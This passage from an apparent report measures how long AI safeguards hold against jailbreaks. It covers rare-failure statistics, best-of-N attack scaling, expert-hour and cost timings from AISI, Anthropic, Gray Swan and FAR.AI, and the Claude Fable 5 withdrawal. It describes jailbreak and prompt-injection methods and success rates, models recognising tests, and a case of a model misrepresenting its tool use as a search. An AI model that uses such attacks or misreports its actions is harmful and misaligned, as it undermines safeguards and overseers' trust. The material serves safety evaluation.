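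In his post about the reports received up to 30 April, Steinberger wrote that their number had "dropped significantly". The published advisories do not clearly show this. In early May they appeared at a rate of 4.5 a day, about two thirds below the February peak but no lower than in the first two weeks.

The pace seems to have fallen after that. At 4.5 a day, the total would have reached almost 1,200 by 23 September, when Segal and colleagues found 629 in GitHub's database. That database includes only advisories GitHub has reviewed, so the true total may be higher, but Radical Notion's count of 680 CVE records is also far below 1,200. The decline could mean that searchers had already found the easier flaws, that they had moved on to other projects, or that the trust model excluded more reports.

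In the outside audit, Trail of Bits used AI tools and human reviewers and confirmed 24 remaining flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). By comparison, a third of the 446 spring advisories in the scanner study were high or critical. The most serious flaws had probably become rarer, though the auditors may have rated severity differently. Some causes were familiar, such as several internal names for the same thing and permissions lost between steps of a task.

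The project fixed the flaws that needed action. Five days after the project announced the results, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw, a missing authorisation check in OpenClaw's Slack component.

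## Predicting rare failures from small tests

OpenClaw's flaws became public once enough people examined its code. People can discover a behavioural flaw in a language model without looking for it, because a failure too rare to appear in a company's tests will still occur in ordinary use if the product has enough users.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every ten million uses. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in n independent uses is

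1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the probability of failure in a single use. The term (1 − p) is the chance that one use goes well, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them do.

Before release, the company tries 100,000 prompts. With p at one in ten million, the formula gives about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, so the model almost certainly passes. After release, people use it 100 million times a day, so the company should expect about ten dangerous answers every day, with the first arriving after two or three hours on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once before release, the company would have needed about 30 million prompts.

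The company doesn't know p, only that 100,000 prompts produced no failure. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n with 95% confidence. (Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n.) Here that is 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers a day at 100 million uses a day. The test result is consistent with both this rate and the one in the example, which is 300 times lower.

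Both calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of real use and that the tester recognises every failure. The prompts can differ in risk, since p can be an average. In practice the risk varies enormously between prompts, and researchers have used that variation to make forecasts.

### Scoring queries by their risk

An ordinary safety test collects one answer per query and marks it safe or unsafe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each query will draw out the bad answer, called its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. An ordinary test would almost always mark the answer safe, even though the query is much more likely to draw out the bad answer than one the model always refuses.

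Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The highest score to expect among n queries is the one where S equals 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

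The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values approach one of three distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight at the high end. They had only an informal argument for that choice, so the method has to be judged by how well it works in practice.

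Suppose the company scores its 100,000 test prompts, and the fitted line shows the highest score rising by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Chance that this query draws out the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the test) | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 1 million | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 10 million | −0.9 | 8.5% |
| 100 million (one day of use) | −0.4 | 22% |

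On this line the average failure rate is still close to one in ten million, or about ten dangerous answers a day. Almost all of these answers come from the riskiest 10,000 of the day's 100 million queries. That is one query in 10,000, so the test contains about ten queries this risky, and they determine the line. If the company asked each of these once, it would probably get only safe answers. It can therefore forecast the failure without having seen it, but only if it can measure probabilities of 0.1% and below. That takes thousands of tries per query, unless the company can calculate the probabilities directly from the model.

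### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, although it could word the same information in many other ways.

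When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. For the average to be that large, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even those misses were small in absolute terms. A forecast that is too low gives a company false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

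Predictions were more accurate in a more realistic but smaller experiment, in which Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the key piece of information. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer without relying on a fixed sentence. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collected harmful answers from that version, and weighted each answer to correct for how much likelier the altered model was to produce it. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking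 the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have for commercial models.

They also showed that a single try can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without any jailbreak. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely response, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in wording also mattered. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, while a paraphrase of it had a 19% chance. A company that tests only one wording of each request could easily miss a wording that gets a harmful answer.

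Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, but both groups came from the same set of paraphrases. Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and "deployment" queries from one source, and said they had not studied what happens when real users' queries differ from the test queries.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker can also raise n deliberately. In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeated harmful requests with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, answered 0.6% of 159 plain requests on a single try. With 100 variations per request the attack succeeded on 41%, and with 10,000 on 78%. The success rate followed a power law,

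−ln(success rate) = a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 tries they could predict success at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average for text, though the forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

The power law was puzzling. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 100% much faster than a power law does. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained that the power law arises because p varies across requests. For example, if half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.01%, then after 100 tries per request the attacker has succeeded on almost all of the easy half and about 1% of the hard half, or about 50% overall.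 After 10,000 tries the overall figure is 82%, and all further gains come from the hard half. With many levels of difficulty, the curves for single requests can add up to a power law.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 tries per request to estimate how p, the chance that a single try succeeds, varies between requests. From that they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their formula multiplies the share of requests that have not succeeded after n tries by (n/N)^α to forecast the share that will still not have succeeded after N tries, where α describes how many very resistant requests there are. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared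 with 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong.

The exact shape of the curve is still in dispute. Biroli (*Escaping Alignment*, 2026) argues that the exponent slowly increases with the number of tries, so an attacker with a large budget would do better than a fixed power law predicts. That would fit the low forecasts Hughes and colleagues reported for easily broken models. Biroli's model used up to 100 variations to predict the results of 10,000. He tested it on five small open language models, mostly by adding random noise to their numerical representations of the text, which a chatbot user cannot do.

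All of these formulas assume that each try is independent of the one before. Many attackers read the refusal and change their approach, and Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks from his model. In the email experiment described earlier, an attacking program that adjusted its text nearly always succeeded, while a fixed set of attacks nearly always failed. Randomly sampling ordinary office mail would not have produced the EchoLeak email either. For an attacker who searches for a flaw, the hours of expert work needed to find it are a better measure than the number of random tries.

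### Forecasts checked against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

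OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. The simulation's typical forecast of the rate itself was off by a factor of 1.5.

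For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They registered their first forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, before looking at the results, so the revised forecasts were not strictly made in advance.

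Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, rather than from people using a new model differently. Without those, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly reassuring about shifts in users' behaviour, but only between similar models a few months apart. The ChatGPT forecasts also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues simulated Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, separately, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees.

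The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during this time, so a forecast can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

The prompts in standard safety tests often don't resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI had warned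 in a separate post that old conversations might not bring out the same failures, because people now use AI differently.

The simulation cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the dangerous answer in the example above is 50 times rarer than that. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. Someone would also have to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. For that to be likely in a sample of about 700,000 replies, the misbehaviour had to occur about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three, which requires only one appearance, would give about one in 230,000.

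They suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, which would bring their method closer to that of Jones and colleagues. The method would still miss failures that depend on something the old conversations could not contain, such as a tool the company adds with the new model.

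## Timing how long safeguards hold against experts

How long it takes to find a flaw depends partly on how many people are looking, so some testers measure how hard a safeguard is to break in expert hours, attempts or money instead of days. Most of them look for universal jailbreaks, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's timings

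The AI Security Institute is a British government body that has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, often in partnership with the companies that make them. Its testers act as attackers and time how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart, using forbidden requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

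The newer system took about forty times as long to break, but the expert had to invent an attack for it, whereas the older system only required finding and applying a known one. If the older system's maker had blocked that one public attack, breaking it might have taken hours too. Much of the improvement may therefore come from blocking attacks that anyone can look up. Blocking them is still valuable, since most attackers are not experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the expert's.

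A single timing also depends partly on luck. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of work, a single result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to about 270 hours.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on the same research, Xander Davies of the institute called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gave two more comparisons.

| What differs | Time to break the weaker case | Time to break the stronger case |
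|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Topic, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Company, latest models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Public reports about a new model often conflict because safeguards hold longer for some topics than for others. A company can truthfully describe strong safeguards against biological misuse on the same day that users post forbidden answers on other topics. The same product can have a discovery lag of minutes for one topic and days for another. Safeguards are weakest on models with downloadable weights, because an attacker can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers.

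The institute found only a weak link between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The comparison covers only about 20 models, so the true link could be considerably stronger. Still, the institute's explanation, that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, fits the table better, because capability cannot explain why one model takes 30 times as long to break on one topic as on others.

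The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, and it continued to find them in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

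Safeguards may have kept improving after the seven-hour result even though GPT-5.5's took only six hours to break, because the topics were different and the attackers had also improved. Davies said that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated methods. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool may need to spend fewer hours to break the same safeguard, so a time in expert hours is only meaningful together with the date of the test and the tools used.

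### Anthropic's invited trial and public challenge

Anthropic has published the largest trials that count hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of safety classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

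Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to test a prototype. About 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. The task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and participants' own reports to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

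None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as those from a model without safeguards, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports combined.

One report at first appeared to answer all ten. Its author had benefited from a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifiers had worked correctly. That is reasonable for a test of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit the same kind of error in a real product. As with Gemini CLI, the attack surface included the ordinary code around the model.

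Willison criticised the goal of the trial because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions is also worrying. By that standard, participants found several flaws. Anthropic set the stricter goal because it reasoned that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Both standards are useful, but the time taken to find a universal jailbreak overstates how long the safeguard held against an attacker who needed only one or two answers.

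The prototype was robust, but it would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but the invited participants had not attacked it.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration system with eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. By 9 February someone had passed all eight using more than one jailbreak, according to a post by Anthropic's Jan Leike that The Decoder (2025) reproduced. By the end of the challenge, a participant had found a universal jailbreak.

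| | Invited trial | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Several differences could explain the result. The public challenge had fewer questions, and its participants learned immediately whether they had succeeded at a level, while the invited participants got feedback only after submitting a report and could then retry once. The public system was probably also less strict, since a demonstration that refused almost half of ordinary requests would not have shown much about a usable product.

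However, chance alone could explain the difference between the two trials. If a universal jailbreak took an average of 3,700 hours to find in both, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. The results are therefore compatible with equally strong safeguards, and they don't show that the public was better at finding jailbreaks than the invited participants.

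### Hours of the finder and hours of everyone

Anthropic continued to pay outsiders to attack later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", defined as attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
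|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so Anthropic no longer had to choose between a strict classifier and a usable product. It is probably also harder to break, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the production version had been as easy to break as the system in the top row, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between some of the trials, which makes the results harder to compare.

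A bounty programme may find no universal jailbreaks even when some exist. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the system that used a lightweight check first, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues report two figures that are easy to confuse. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking the production version, and the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability spent 30 hours. The 30 hours exclude the time of everyone who found nothing, so predicting when one of many attackers will succeed requires the total. The finder's hours suggest how quickly a single person could succeed.

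Neither figure measures how useful the answers were to an attacker. Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its GPQA accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A jailbreak found in 30 hours is less dangerous than that time suggests if its instructions are unreliable.

### Attempts in a public competition

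Counting attempts avoids the need to estimate hours. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a competition with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, a medical office's agent was allowed to discuss only the current patient's records, and the attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's.

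More than 62,000 attempts, about one in 29, succeeded, and participants got every model to break every rule. Attacks hidden in documents or other data that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The most damaging prompt injections in the past also arrived in emails and files.

The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per rule, the models broke 20% to 60% of their rules. With ten attempts, most models broke nearly all of them, and within 100 attempts nearly every model had broken most of its rules.

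These small numbers measure how easily an attacker can reuse known attacks on a new product, not how much work it takes to discover a flaw. Almost 2,000 people had already done the work of discovery, and the test drew its ten attempts from their successful attacks. Reuse also matters because a company that releases an agent today faces what people learned from attacking earlier ones. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too.

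Counting attempts is also an imprecise way to measure effort, because one attempt may take a second to generate and another an afternoon to write, and the count leaves out the thinking between attempts. The agents' tools were simulated, so no data left a real system. The results date from early 2025, and the public's later failure to trick the email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models have improved since then, though those attackers had a single target and no collection of proven attacks.

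### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI research organisation in Berkeley, measured the cost of breaking leading models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested every model on the same 1,500 combinations, of which 1,000 were random and 500 were put together by an experienced red-teamer.

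The tests had three stages, so that only promising combinations went through the most extensive testing. Each stage covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. Finally, Timm and colleagues tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that area and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

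| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

A jailbreak counted as "universal" here if it worked in just one of the five areas, a weaker standard than in Anthropic's trials. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the random combinations mostly worked in only one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the $58 attack on Grok by describing it as working across every area. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking, Grok's weakest area, cost $24.

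Unlike the institute's hours, the dollar figures allow comparisons between models that received the same attacks. But they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the risk of getting caught, although a company might well notice an account that sends hundreds of requests about explosives. On the other hand, random search is inefficient. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so someone with experience would pay much less than $58.

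The $14,200 is the least that a random search for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost, not an estimate of the actual cost. All 1,000 combinations that FAR.AI tested failed, which by the rule of three is compatible with a success rate of up to 3 in 1,000. The lower limit depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tested 2,000 combinations without success, the limit would have roughly doubled, though the models would have been no stronger.

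FAR.AI also deliberately excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which probably explains its disagreement with the AI Security Institute. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in any area for GPT-5.5, yet the institute had found one for hacking in six hours. At $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, far less than the lower limit for GPT-5.5's successor. The institute's pre-launch results for GPT-5.6 suggest the same, though OpenAI fixed those particular attacks before FAR.AI's test. Finding no jailbreak with a fixed set of attacks shows that a product resists attacks already in circulation, but it is weak evidence that the product would resist an expert who can keep trying.

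New versions did not always do better either. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 using combinations, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of work on layered defences, which agrees with the institute's view that effort matters more than capability.

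### Who decides what counts as broken

All these measures run until a judge, usually another AI system, decides that an attack has succeeded. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 hand-labelled responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed jailbreaks at that rate throughout, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

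*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used automated judges with human labels and concluded that the choice of judge is an important source of variation between studies. There is also no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. One laboratory's result of seven hours and another's of 30 hours may differ only because one laboratory required more complete answers.

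### From expert hours to calendar days

Despite these problems, effort can be converted into an expected discovery lag. If a flaw takes T hours of work to find on average, and N attackers each spend h hours a day looking for it, the expected number of days is

T / (N × h)

The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work, so we use 3,700 hours for T and assume each attacker spends two hours a day.

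| Attackers | Hours of work per day | Expected days to first discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 185 |
| 100 | 200 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9 |

The same safeguard would last about six months on average in an obscure product and about two days in a famous one. With 100 attackers, there is about a 50% chance that one of them gets past it within 13 days.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

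- Every hour of work is equally likely to lead to the discovery, whoever does it and however long they have been trying.
- The attackers do not repeat one another's work.
- The maker does not change the safeguard in the meantime.
- T is known, although here it rests on a single success and could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

Relaxing these assumptions lengthens the expected time. If half the work repeats what someone else has tried, the time doubles. If only one attacker in ten has the necessary skill and the others contribute nothing, it increases tenfold, to 185 days for 100 attackers.

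The least realistic assumption is that an attacker is equally likely to succeed in every hour, because attackers have to learn how a system reacts before they can break it. If nobody can succeed with less than 30 hours of their own work, the time the successful finder needed against Anthropic's production version, then even 1,000 attackers working two hours a day would need at least 15 days. Adding more people then shortens the wait only up to a point, after which it depends on how many hours a day the most determined attacker works. Sharing partial results would shorten it again, since one person could start where another had stopped.

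A safeguard that an expert can break in 10 minutes, or for $58, will not last through the first day of a popular product. Even seven hours is only one working day for one expert, so the fortyfold improvement that the AI Security Institute reported might delay a public jailbreak by only a day or two if experts start looking immediately. The institute still considers such delays useful when they keep a dangerous capability from becoming cheap and widely available, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

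## Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government restricted its export because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's staff, governments and outside companies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon took at most two days to find the flaw that led to the withdrawal.

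Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considers the Mythos models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it offered the previous version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. It released Mythos 5 to similar partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 to the public with all safeguards in place. Fable 5's safety classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

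### Testing before the launch

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This offers limited reassurance, because participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge needed about 3,700 hours to find one. If a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 were equally hard to find, 1,000 hours of testing would have a 76% chance of missing it (e^(−1,000/3,700) ≈ 0.76).

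Other testers focused on known attacks. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

The UK AI Security Institute got further, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security policy think tank CNAS, cites the documentation that Anthropic published with the model. The institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if the institute's attack worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but a skilled team had a partial jailbreak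 before the public did.

### From release to withdrawal

The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after the release, when a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, and claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic added that users can often talk the model out of its own refusals, but that separate classifiers still block the most dangerous requests.

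0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, reported that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. This may not conflict with the partner's finding that none of 30 public techniques worked, because the partner tested only harmful hacking requests, and a jailbreak can work on other topics that the classifiers do not cover. 0DIN also benefits when models look easy to break.

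Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to get Mythos Preview, so its researchers may have known better than most users what to try. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

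A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

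Anthropic had at most three days between Amazon's private report and the withdrawal of the product, compared with the 90 days common in coordinated disclosure.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

The report showed that Amazon's researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one, although its safeguards were set to block such requests. Nobody disputed this, but people disagreed about how dangerous it was.

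The government saw the jailbreak as a way past the safeguards of the most capable hacking model on the market. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version in public. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

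Other concerns may have influenced the decision. Semafor, as Nolan recounts, reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, CyberScoop reported. The government did not publish the order, which made its reasons harder to assess.

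Anthropic's main argument was that the finding gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when tested on the same material. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic had warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

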